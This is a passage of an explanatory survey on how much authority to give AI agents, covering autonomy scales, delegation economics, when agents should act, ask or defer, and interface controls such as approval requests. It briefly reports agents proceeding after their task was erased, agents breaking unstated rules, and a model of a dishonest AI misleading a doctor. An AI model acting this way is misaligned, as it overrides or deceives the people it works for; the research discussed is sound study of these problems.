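The table below shows where three versions of the trip fall on each scale. The last column assumes the agent takes no messages while it works and reports the booking when it finishes.

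| Scale | Travel site that lists every flight | Agent that asks before it pays | Agent that books alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Four stages | High for gathering, medium for analysis, low for deciding and acting | High for the first three, with approval for acting | High for all four |
| Miller: task | Looking up fares | The whole trip | The whole trip |
| Miller: authority | Full, but only over looking up fares | Approval | Inform |
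| Miller: resources | None of her money | Her card, once she approves | Her card |
| Feng and colleagues | 1, operator | 4, approver | 5, observer |
| Morris and colleagues | 1, tool | 4, expert | 5, agent |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 1, restricted | 3, intermediate | 5, full |
| OECD | Human support | Human in the loop | Human out of the loop |

### When she chooses and how much it settles

The scales largely agree about these three systems, but it is easy to design a fourth that they disagree about. Suppose an agent asks the traveler, before booking anything, whether she would rather fly on Sunday evening for half the price. After she answers, it buys the ticket without asking again and sends her the itinerary.

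This agent acts and then reports, so it is at level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, two levels above the agent that asks before it pays. Yet it gave her the more important choice. The other agent showed her a Monday flight and a price, and nothing on the screen would have made her think of Sunday. Going by user roles, the order is reversed, because consulting her about preferences is level 3 and asking for approval is level 4. (The fit is imperfect, since Feng and colleagues expect an agent at level 3 to get her approval for the payment too.)

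A scale of authority records who makes the final decision before the machine acts, but earlier steps may already have settled nearly everything. One rough measure of how much a choice settles is the number of options it selects from, expressed in bits. Choosing one of 400 flights takes log₂ 400, or about 8.6 bits of information. Choosing one of three takes about 1.6 bits, and a yes or no takes at most 1. By this measure, the traveler loses far more control between levels 2 and 3, when the site cuts the list to three, than between levels 3 and 5, when the machine starts making bookings.

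Like a count of choices, this measure ignores the stakes, so choosing between Sunday and Monday counts the same as choosing between an aisle and a window seat. If the site shortened the list using priorities she wrote, she supplied some of the missing 7 bits. The measure does show that equal steps on the scale can reduce her contribution to the decision by very different amounts.

Scales of authority also don't measure how much the user decided beforehand. One traveler might tell her agent to get her to Los Angeles on Monday, while another gives his agent a flight number, a seat, a hotel and a spending limit. If both agents book alone and report back, they are both at level 7. Miller's abstraction dimension separates the two cases, because the second traveler has delegated several small tasks instead of one large one. It works less well for a traveler who hands over the whole trip with two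 pages of priorities, because the constraints Miller allows supervisors to attach to a task don't change its place in the hierarchy.

### The case against levels

The bluntest rejection of levels of autonomy is in the US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). A task force advising the Secretary of Defense reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and concluded that the Pentagon should stop using levels.

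Part of the complaint was that developers had misused Sheridan's levels. According to the task force, Sheridan had offered them as a vocabulary for describing what a person and a machine were doing at a given moment, but developers had treated them as a roadmap in which each level was harder to build than the last and a vehicle stayed at one level for a whole mission. In practice, a mission consists of many functions, some running at once, and a person may control one while software handles another, which puts the system at several levels at the same time.

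The task force also thought roadmaps made developers concentrate on what the computer could do alone. The resulting systems were brittle, and the military needed extra people to cover the gaps. The task force wanted designers to consider who in the chain of command uses each function, how the division of work changes during a mission, and what each design gives up. For example, software that finds the best plan for expected conditions may perform poorly in unexpected ones.

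These are good reasons not to assign a single autonomy level to a whole aircraft or AI agent. They are weaker reasons not to assign a level to each task, which Miller had already proposed. An agent can have Inform authority over flights and Approval authority over hotels, and his scheme doesn't prevent either from changing halfway through the trip.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich raise a different objection. They argue that levels describe how to divide work, but designers mostly need to know how people and machines depend on each other. With their methods, a designer asks who could do each part of a job, who could help, and what each would need to see, predict and direct in the other's work. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes these methods as a promising way to analyze how people and machines could share work and support each other.

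The agent can complete the payment step by itself, but only the traveler knows that her meeting starts at one. To catch a bad booking, she has to see the arrival time and the length of the connection. An approval screen that shows both is at level 5, but so is one that shows only the price and a green button. The level therefore doesn't indicate whether she has the information she needs to judge the booking.

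EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports on a special journal issue in which specialists argued over levels of automation. David Kaber, who had helped develop one of the taxonomies, opened the issue with a paper on the problems of modeling automation in levels, though he still wanted to improve them. In their reply, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning suggest abandoning them instead. Much of their argument is that experiments on levels have not predicted how skilled operators perform in complex workplaces. They also describe two groups of practitioners who tried using levels and found them of little use.

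Several airlines wrote policies that defined levels of automation for their pilots as a strict hierarchy. But pilots can turn on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, and the combinations couldn't be ranked from low to high. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. A group working on automated oil drilling had discussed levels of automation over five or six meetings. When the speaker at a 2014 workshop asked whether anyone there found the concept useful, nobody said yes.

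Jamieson and Skraaning anticipate the reply that designers could use a separate scale for each stage or function and change levels as conditions change. They think this would only describe individual situations, without making general predictions that could help a designer. Their objection is fair, since a full account of a week's travel in Miller's terms might have dozens of entries and be more of a specification than a scale.

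### The defenders' replies

According to the National Academies' summary, Kaber and Mica Endsley answered in 2018 that levels give "semi-autonomous" a precise meaning by showing the ways a person and a machine can share control of a function. They added that levels let researchers study systematically how automation affects people's workload, performance and situation awareness, and that levels can change while a system is running. They also argued that designers have to make the decisions that levels describe, whatever term they use.

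The Defense Science Board's complaint about vehicles fixed at one level was about how developers had used the idea of levels, and the point about changing levels answers it. The point about designers is also hard to deny, because someone has to decide whether an agent waits for approval before it pays, and "level 5" is a quick way to write that down. But that doesn't make the level the most important decision, as the two approval screens show.

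Their claim about research is the most disputed. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that a mix of simplifying and elaborating the model can address some of Kaber's concerns about using it in design, while Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the concept itself is faulty and that no refinement will fix it. The two sides are partly discussing different uses. A level can be a good label for what an experimenter varied but a poor basis for predicting what will happen in a nuclear plant.

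### Control and automation as separate dimensions

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) criticizes levels of autonomy for putting human control at one end of a line and automation at the other, which leads designers to assume that more of one means less of the other. He includes his own textbook among the works that repeated this idea, and quotes Sheridan's surprise in 2000 at how seriously people had taken the levels. He proposes a diagram with separate axes for human control and automation, so that a product can be high on both.

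He illustrates it with four ways to give a hospital patient pain medication.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lock prevents overdoses | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software chooses a safe dose for her condition |
| Low human control | A drip delivers a fixed dose at regular times | Software sets the doses from the time of day, her activity and body sensors |

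A patient's control over her pain medication is valuable because sensors can't measure how much pain she feels. Shneiderman doesn't want high human control everywhere, since an airbag has to open faster than anyone could decide to open it. Someone learning the piano, however, wants to do the playing.

He also considers both too much automation and too much human control dangerous. Boeing left the automatic system involved in the 737 MAX crashes out of the pilots' manual and didn't train them to override it. He approves of some limits on human control, such as locks that stop a pilot from reversing the engines' thrust before a sensor shows that the plane is on the ground.

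Most of his examples of high control and high automation divide the decisions between the person and the machine. An elevator passenger chooses the floor, and the software selects which car to send. A resident chooses the temperature, and the thermostat determines when the heating runs. A photographer chooses the picture and the moment, and her phone sets the aperture and corrects for her shaking hand. With the pain pump, the patient decides when to request a dose, and the software determines how much she gets.

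When a person and a machine want different things for the same decision, only one of them can decide. If the patient wants a dose now and the software's limit rules it out, either her request or the limit has to be overridden. Some robot arms blend the two commands, but the machine's share of control can still rise only if the person's falls. For a single contested decision, the one-dimensional scale that Shneiderman criticizes is therefore correct.

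Automation and human control can both be high for the same decision if automation means doing the work rather than making the choice. For example, a travel site may price 400 flights, rank them by the traveler's priorities, and buy the one she picks. She still makes the decision even though software does nearly all the work.

Machine autonomy and human control can also both be high if the machine chooses provisionally and the person can easily change the result. A phone camera chooses where to focus many times a minute without the photographer's input, but if it focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, she can tap the face to move the focus. This works because she sees the mistake at once and can easily fix it. An agent that provisionally picks an aisle seat could leave the traveler just as much control, but one that buys a nonrefundable ticket could not.

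Giving up some decisions can increase a person's control over the result. People who shared control of a robot arm with a model had less control over each movement but more control over whether the task got done. Shneiderman's diagram makes much more sense for a whole task than for each decision within it.

His term "human control" can also obscure who has control. He wants cars in 2040 to have a high level of human control, but expects that drivers may eventually need less as regional centers, like those for air traffic, manage thousands of cars. His best pain pump design includes a hospital center that monitors hundreds of pumps. Such centers may well make the cars and pumps safer, but the people working in them are not the drivers or patients. He calls for objective measures of control and automation for particular tasks. To be useful to patients, a measure of control would have to count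 their control separately from the hospital's.

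## When a machine should act, ask or leave the decision

A scale of autonomy describes how much authority an agent has, but not how much it should have. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how much authority to give an employee. Computer scientists have since studied when a program should interrupt its user with a question and when it should leave the decision to her.

### How much to let an agent choose

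Suppose the best hotel for the traveler costs somewhere between $100 and $300 a night. Only her agent knows which cheap hotels are noisy and which expensive ones are worth the money, but it earns a commission, so it would always spend $20 more than is best for her. She could choose the price herself, let the agent choose, or let it choose any price up to a limit.

The economist Bengt Holmström analyzed this kind of problem in 1977. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, describe his standard case. The right action, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the agent knows it. The agent prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. The person's loss is the square of the gap between the action and θ, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. In the hotel example, $100 corresponds to 0, $300 to 1, and the $20 bias to b = 0.1.

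- If she decides alone, her best choice is the midpoint, 0.5. Her expected loss is the average of (θ − 0.5)², which is 1/12, or about 0.083.
- If the agent chooses freely, it is always 0.1 too high, so the loss is 0.1², or 0.010.
- If the agent may choose anything up to 0.9, nothing changes while θ is below 0.8. That is 80 percent of cases, each with a loss of 0.010, and they add 0.008 to the average. When θ is above 0.8, the agent wants more than 0.9 and has to settle for 0.9. The right action is then somewhere between 0.8 and 1, so the average loss is 0.2²/12, or about 0.0033. These cases add 0.0007, for a total of 0.0087.

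The limit works better than deciding alone because the agent can still use what it knows in most cases. It also works better than free choice because it applies only at the top of the range, where the agent would set the price $20 too high and a fixed price of $280 is right on average. The best limit in this model is 1 − b, and a stricter one soon stops helping. At 0.8, the expected loss is back to 0.010 because the limit is too low in two-thirds of the cases it affects.

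With a bias of 0.1, the limit reduces the loss by only 13 percent, but the reduction grows with the bias. At a bias of 0.3, the loss is 0.090 if the agent chooses freely, which is worse than if she decides alone, but a limit of 0.7 brings it down to 0.054. An agent she shouldn't trust to choose freely can therefore still be worth using. At a bias of 0.5, the best limit is 0.5, the price she would have picked without the agent. *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) works out the best set of permitted choices for other distributions and biases, and shows when common arrangements are optimal.

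*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a person does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to ask for its advice and then choose for herself, unless their interests conflict a lot relative to her uncertainty. In the hotel example, she can't take an exact recommendation at face value, because the agent would inflate it. It can credibly tell her only whether θ is below or above 0.3, and she would then choose the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. (When θ is exactly 0.3, the agent wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting.) Her expected loss is about 0.031, about three times what it would be if she let the agent choose freely.

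Dessein also finds that keeping a right of veto usually leaves the person worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, argues that delegation's advantage over a veto disappears in another reasonable model. This bears on AI agents because an "approve" button is a veto. But the economic models assume an agent that shapes its proposals around what the person will accept. If an AI agent instead proposes what it would have booked anyway, the person loses only the time she spends using the veto.

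The standard model also assumes that the agent already knows the answer. Ball and Gao study an agent that has to make an effort to find out, and show that forbidding the choice it would make without looking can help. With a bias of 0.1, an uninformed agent would choose 0.6, or $220. If she rules out prices around $220, guessing becomes less attractive, so the agent has more reason to research the hotels. For some levels of required effort, she is better off with a slightly biased agent than an unbiased one, because forbidding the agent's preferred guess hurts her less when she would have guessed differently. This might matter if an agent's developer pays for every search it runs.

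### Acting, asking and waiting

Those limits are set before the agent starts. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), the computer scientist Eric Horvitz considered what software should do at a particular moment when its user's goal is uncertain. He was responding to the debate between direct manipulation and agents, and wanted to combine the two. His test system, LookOut, worked inside Microsoft's email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment for her to check.

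The choice depends on that probability and on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose the traveler has typed "get me to Los Angeles on Monday," and p is the probability that she also wants a hotel. Booking a nonrefundable room she doesn't want is a loss of 6, failing to book one she does want is a loss of 2, and getting it right is a loss of 0. The expected loss is 6(1 − p) from booking and 2p from not booking. These are equal when p is 0.75, so the agent should book only if p is higher.

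Now suppose the agent can ask her and always get the right answer, but the interruption counts as a loss of 0.5. Asking is better than not booking when 2p is more than 0.5, which means p is above 0.25. It is better than booking when 6(1 − p) is more than 0.5, which means p is below about 0.92.

| Probability she wants a hotel | Cost of not booking | Cost of booking | Cost of asking | Best choice |
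|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.5 | Don't book |
| 50% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | Ask |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Ask |
| 95% | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Book |

The thresholds depend on the costs. If the room is refundable and an unwanted booking costs only 1, the agent should ask between 25 and 50 percent and book above that. If the room is nonrefundable but she is in a meeting, so that an interruption costs 1, the agent should ask between 50 and 83 percent, and if the interruption costs more than 1.5, it should never ask. The coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested barely adjusted for the stakes.

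LookOut users could enter their own costs or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz also thought the costs should change with the user's attention, since an unwanted action is more annoying to someone concentrating on something else. His group recorded how long people read a message before opening the calendar. The time rose with the length of the message and then leveled off, so LookOut adjusted its wait to match. If it asked a question and got no reply, it apologized and disappeared.

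He also recommended doing less when the software is unsure. If LookOut couldn't find a specific time in a message, it opened the calendar at the most likely day, week or month and left the rest to the user. The traveler's agent could similarly reserve a room she can cancel, which is often better than buying one or interrupting her.

### Passing a case to a person

Horvitz's rule assumes that the user knows the answer. For many decisions the user may be wrong too, so the machine has to compare the user's likely mistakes with its own. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call this "learning to defer." They train a model to either make a prediction or pass the case to a person, and judge it by how well the model and person perform together.

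Earlier systems passed a case to a person when the model's confidence was low, with a fixed penalty for each pass. That works only if the person is equally good at every case. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognizing a type without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing that type, the model should make the prediction even when its confidence is low. A model might also pass the doctor fewer cases from a group that the doctor is biased against.

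Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is for the machine to defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the machine's best answer. For example, a machine that is 70 percent sure should defer if people like this user are right 80 percent of the time in similar cases, but answer if they are right 60 percent of the time.

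Their method adds "defer" to the answers a model can give, so a model that sorts images into ten categories would have eleven outputs. Training always rewards the model for putting probability on the correct category, and also rewards it for putting probability on "defer" if the person got that example right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best rule for when to answer and when to defer. Because one model learns to classify and to defer together, it can concentrate on the cases that the person gets wrong.

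Mozannar and Sontag tested this on small photographs of animals and vehicles, using a simulated person based on real annotators' answers. The simulated person alone was right 95.2 percent of the time.

| Method | Share handled by the machine | Accuracy on those | Accuracy of machine and person together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to defer | 51.7% | 99.2% | 96.3% |
| Comparing separate confidence scores | 79.5% | 96.1% | 95.1% |

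Learning to defer was more accurate, but the second method did about as well as the person alone while leaving her only a fifth of the images, so it could be the better choice if her time is expensive. The rule can account for her time with a penalty for each case passed to her, much like Horvitz's penalty for asking a question.

Pairing a machine with a fair-minded person doesn't guarantee fair results. In another of their tests, a classifier's rate of wrongly flagging tweets as offensive was 0.23 higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The simulated person's gap was 0.03. When the two worked together using confidence scores, the gap rose to 0.45. Learning to defer did not do significantly better on this measure.

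Learning to defer suits questions of fact better than questions of taste. The agent can probably judge better than the traveler whether a 40-minute connection is too short, so it has little reason to ask her. But she knows best whether she would rather pay more than risk the short connection. She may also know some facts better than the agent does, such as when her meeting starts.

### Whether AI agents ask at the right moments

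In most agents built on language models, the model decides whether to ask a question the same way it decides on any other step, without calculating a probability and comparing it with a threshold. Recent studies suggest it often decides badly.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted agents partway through a task and replaced the task description with "xxxx." GPT-5.6 Sol carried on with an ordinary action in 94.6 percent of its responses on a simulated shopping site, 81.3 percent in a simulated household and 36.7 percent in a simulated science laboratory. The agents could still see what they had done so far, which sometimes gave a strong hint about what to do next. But in some responses, they acknowledged that the task was missing and went ahead anyway.

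Agents also seem to handle some gaps in their instructions much better than others. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks and created versions in which the goal, the context or the rules were vague or missing. It tested five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model tools and runs its steps), for 20,160 runs in total.

| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
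|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Users can usually see the failure when an agent lacks a goal, but missing rules are harder to notice because the agent finishes the job while breaking them. If the traveler's company bans a certain airline and nobody tells the agent, she will get a valid ticket and may not learn about the problem until she files her expenses.

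Nobody answered the agents' questions in this study, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the results of each run that included a question with the same agent's average results on the complete instructions. Estimated success rose from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when the rules were missing. The small gain for missing rules is partly unavoidable, since an agent can hardly ask about a rule it has no reason to suspect. But agents given vague rules did have something to ask about, and their success still rose only from 33.7 to 36.8 percent.

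The harness strongly affected how often agents asked, as it did for one model in Ji and colleagues' study. Agents asked in 26.6 percent of runs with incomplete instructions in a harness called NullClaw, but in only 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. If a traveler's agent never asks anything, the cause may therefore be the harness rather than the model.

Questions also have to come early enough. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from each task and supplied it later, at a fixed point in the agent's work. They stopped the agents from asking questions so that only the timing varied. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on a set of short tasks.

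| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone 30 percent of the way through the task. Information about inputs lost its value more slowly, perhaps because agents could find some of it themselves, and very late information seemed to do harm. Some groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain. On a set of programming tasks, telling agents a missing rule still helped 90 percent of the way through (68 percent success, compared with 56 percent without it).

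Gulati and colleagues then let three models ask questions at any point, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, with its first question coming 43 percent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, at about the halfway point. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an over-asker, which seems harsh because every task had something missing, though some of the gaps were harmless. Judging by the table above, when it asked was a bigger problem than how often. All three models are now well behind the leading ones, but *AM-Bench* tested newer models and found that they also asked few questions.

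### Teaching agents to ask

Telling a model to ask more doesn't solve this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to get the missing information. They propose training with two rewards. The first depends on whether the request was ambiguous, and teaches the model when to ask. The second measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that another model assigns to the correct answer, and teaches it what to ask. The second reward would be small for "Any preferences?" but could be large for "Do you need a hotel?"

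A test of such training has to penalize needless questions as well as missed ones. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) combines precision, the share of an agent's questions that were relevant, with recall, the share of the task's gaps that those questions resolved. The score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a task has three gaps and an agent asks two irrelevant questions and two that resolve one gap each, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 0.67, so it scores 0.57. If it asks only the two useful questions, it scores 0.8.

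Trained agents can judge fairly well when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions and made the right decision about whether to ask in 84 percent of all cases, including clear ones. Some other methods that asked at a similar rate were much less accurate. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask questions about programming tasks matched GPT-5's performance while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. It learned to favor questions that were relevant to the task and that users could answer. A traveler, for example, can say whether she needs a hotel but not which fare class allows a same-day change.

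These studies mostly use simulated users, who reply at once and never get annoyed, so they measure the benefit of a question better than the burden it puts on the user. *LHAW* (2026), the source of Gulati and colleagues' tasks, partly accounts for this burden. It varied how burdensome agents believed it was to ask, and measured the improvement per question.

### When the assumptions fail

Horvitz's thresholds depend on accurate cost estimates. If the unwanted room is for three nights and costs 18 instead of 6, the agent should ask unless it is at least 97 percent sure. If it still uses the old threshold and books at 95 percent, the expected cost is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for asking. Letting users set the thresholds helps only if they know the costs, and people are often poor judges of when to delegate.

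The probabilities also have to be calibrated, meaning that things the agent considers 95 percent likely happen 95 percent of the time. If they happen only 80 percent of the time, the agent will book the hotel at an expected cost of 1.2 when it should have asked. A missing rule is worse, because the agent may assign no probability to a problem it hasn't thought of. A fixed requirement to ask before any nonrefundable purchase might solve that, but better calibration wouldn't.

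Asking is less useful when the person may not answer in time. Suppose there is only an even chance that the traveler sees the message before the last room sells, and the agent books nothing if she doesn't reply. The expected loss from asking is now 0.5 + p, because half the time she misses out on a room she may have wanted. The agent should then ask only when p is between 50 and 79 percent, instead of between 25 and 92 percent. If she does reply but approves everything without reading it, as people tend to after many requests, asking is always worse than booking, because it leads to the same bookings and also interrupts her.

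Learning to defer also assumes that the person's error rate stays as it was when the developers measured it. A doctor who used to see every scan and now sees only the difficult ones may become better or worse at them. Work such as *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) no longer treats the expert as fixed.

All these models also assume that what the person wants is fixed before the machine asks. An agent that considered only the probability that the traveler wanted a Sunday flight would have estimated it at close to zero and never mentioned the fare that changed her mind. Asking her would have been valuable because the question would have told her about that fare.

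Finally, the person may not know the agent's bias. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider it unrealistic to assume that she knows an AI agent's bias. They prove that a person should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if the agent's values are almost perfectly aligned with hers and she trusts its beliefs completely. Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less alignment and trust.

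Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a bet on rain. A ticket costs 55 cents and pays a dollar if it rains, so a person who thinks the chance is 50 percent would decline it. Her agent's estimates are too cautious but always lean the right way. It estimates 60 percent when it is going to rain and 40 percent when it isn't. If she delegates the decision, the agent buys the ticket only when it will rain and makes 45 cents each time. If the ticket cost 90 cents, the agent would never buy it, although she would if she saw the 60 percent estimate, since the agent gives that estimate only when it will rain. Delegating would still leave her no worse off than deciding alone. But Herrmann and colleagues warn that a more capable agent may also face different decisions from those she would have faced, so its record on her usual problems may not be a good guide.

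A limit can protect her even if she misjudges the agent's bias. Suppose she caps the hotel at 0.9, or $280, because she thinks the bias is 0.1. If the agent has no bias, the cap raises her expected loss by only 0.0003. If the bias is really 0.3, the cap reduces her expected loss from 0.090 to 0.063. The cap doesn't help if the agent favors hotels that are too cheap.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies an AI that might be trying to do harm. In the paper's model, a doctor knows what share of patients need a treatment, and the AI tells her how that need is related to another trait. A dishonest AI has to keep its lies consistent with what she already knows. Suppose 40 percent of patients need treatment, and they are exactly the patients who have the trait. The AI could claim that nobody with the trait needs treatment and that two-thirds of the others do. That would still mean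 40 percent of all patients need treatment, so she would believe it, treat everyone without the trait, and make the wrong decision for every patient.

She can prevent this by restricting what the AI sees. If 25 percent of patients need treatment and the AI can use only a trait that 1 percent of them have, it can mislead her about that 1 percent at most. It can't persuade her to treat the other 99 percent, because she knows that only about a quarter of them could need it. But the restriction also means that an honest AI can help only the same 1 percent, so how much she lets the AI see should depend on how likely she thinks it is to be honest.

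## Designing systems between the two

Designers of intermediate systems have to decide which choices to give back to the person, when to do so, and what information to include. A good rule for deciding whether to ask does little to help the traveler if the agent asks after it has paid or leaves out the arrival time.

Most of these systems share some controls. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that has many of them. Its agents browse the web, write code and handle files, while the user follows along in a chat window and a live view of the agents' browser.

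### What each control gives back

An editable plan lets the person choose the method before work starts. Magentic-UI lists its intended steps in plain English, and the user can change them until she presses "Accept Plan." Suppose she asks for a laptop charger and the plan begins with a search on Amazon. Her request was clear, but if she knows that only the manufacturer sells the official charger, she can change that step. The traveler might read "Search for flights on Monday" and realize that she could leave on Sunday. But the plan doesn't mention Sunday, so she would have to think of it herself, before seeing any prices.

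A checkpoint lets her choose later, when she has results to look at. An agent that stopped after its search could show her the Sunday fare. But it would then have to wait for her reply, and if she is at lunch for an hour, it may lose the fare.

With an approval request, a system asks the user for a yes or no just before it takes a particular action. To limit these requests, Magentic-UI's developers sorted actions by whether the user could reverse them. The agents can scroll down a page without asking but must ask before uploading a file. For uncertain cases, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. Twelve people tried the system by having it order a pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium ticket prices at the same time. Half of them thought it didn't need to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart, while four said they wanted it to ask before paying. Four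 also wanted a third answer besides yes and no, which makes sense because people often want to approve an action with a change, such as booking a ticket but with an aisle seat.

Once a person sets spending and access limits, they apply whether or not she is watching. Magentic-UI users can list the websites its browsing agent may visit, and the agent has to ask before going anywhere else. A payment card can similarly limit spending by declining charges over $600. But a fixed limit doesn't account for the quality of a purchase, so the card would decline an excellent fare at $610 and allow a terrible one at $590.

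Interruption and takeover let the person choose when to step in. A Magentic-UI user can pause the agents at any time, or take control of their browser to type a password or pick a different seat on a shuttle. She then has to tell the agents what she changed. Both controls depend on her noticing that something needs attention, and one participant said watching the whole time "defeats the whole purpose."

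Undo lets users reverse an action after the AI has taken it, so they spend time only on results they dislike. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design proposal for AI in virtual and augmented reality, combines approval with undo. In one of its examples, an air traffic manager can take back any clearance the AI drafted until the system transmits it, and most kinds of undo have a similar deadline.

An activity record helps users decide whether to undo an agent's action while they still can. Magentic-UI keeps text and screenshots of its agents' steps, but its users differed greatly in how closely they checked them. One went through all the code and screenshots. Another noticed that the agents had taken aquarium prices from an unofficial site and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

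### Planning and working jointly

Mozannar and colleagues also tested how much a user's help improves results. They used 162 questions from a benchmark for AI assistants and had a language model play the user, with access to a human-written plan for solving each question. The agents completed 30.3 percent of the tasks alone and 51.9 percent with the simulated user. The agents asked for help during the work in only 10 percent of tasks.

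The gain is large, but the agents had more help than it first appears. The simulated user also commented on their plans beforehand, and it supplied the final answer in 18 percent of tasks because the agents had none. It had access to human-written plans, which often contained the correct answer. In the extreme case, its own answers could account for most of the improvement. A simulated user with a stronger model but no access to the plans raised the success rate to 42.6 percent.

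In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built an agent into a document editor for scientists and studied real users working with it. The agent proposes a plan for tackling a research question, and each step has a switch that assigns it to the agent or the researcher. The researcher can run the steps one at a time or let the agent continue until it reaches a step assigned to her. She can also correct the agent's results, such as by removing irrelevant papers, and change the remaining steps based on what it found.

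Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent, using unfinished questions from their own projects. They found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 versus 3 for the chat window, and nobody rated Cocoa lower. They didn't find Cocoa significantly more useful or significantly harder to use. They spent about a third of the session passively reading the agent's output with Cocoa, and more than half with the chat window. They edited 28 of the 86 steps and reassigned 15, so they accepted most of what the agent proposed.

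Some systems ran one step at a time so that an early mistake wouldn't spoil later steps. Others let the agent keep going and corrected it afterwards, because that saved time when nothing needed fixing.

Most participants in the lab gave nearly every step to the agent, partly to see what it could do. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on real projects and kept more steps for themselves, including strategic decisions, close reading and developing arguments. One often kept the last step, which concerned the project's main new idea, because they didn't trust the agent with something nobody had done before. Short lab studies may therefore exaggerate how much work people want to hand over, although seven volunteers is a small group.

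A larger study, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), found more problems with joint planning. In a simulation, 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers examined the effect of involving people at each stage. Involvement helped people fix bad plans and mistakes in carrying them out, but it also took a lot of mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions, and sometimes made the plans worse.

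It also did not help people judge when to trust the agent. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. The traveler could easily make this mistake with the plan "Search Monday flights, pick the cheapest nonstop, book it," because every step sounds sensible and nothing suggests that she should consider Sunday. He and colleagues recommend adjusting people's involvement to the task and the user instead of requiring the same amount every time.

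### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before every command and file change. Users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It also led to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users accepted 93 percent of requests at the time. By August 2026 they accepted 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected only 3 percent of requests for a single permission, but 39 percent of the plans Claude presented.

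These figures could be consistent with careful review of single requests. If 97 percent of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of them. A plan also contains more to object to. Someone with a 3 percent chance of objecting to each step would reject about 39 percent of sixteen-step plans, since 1 − 0.97¹⁶ is roughly 0.39. But reviewing the plan takes one interruption instead of sixteen, so asking for approval of the whole plan may still be better.

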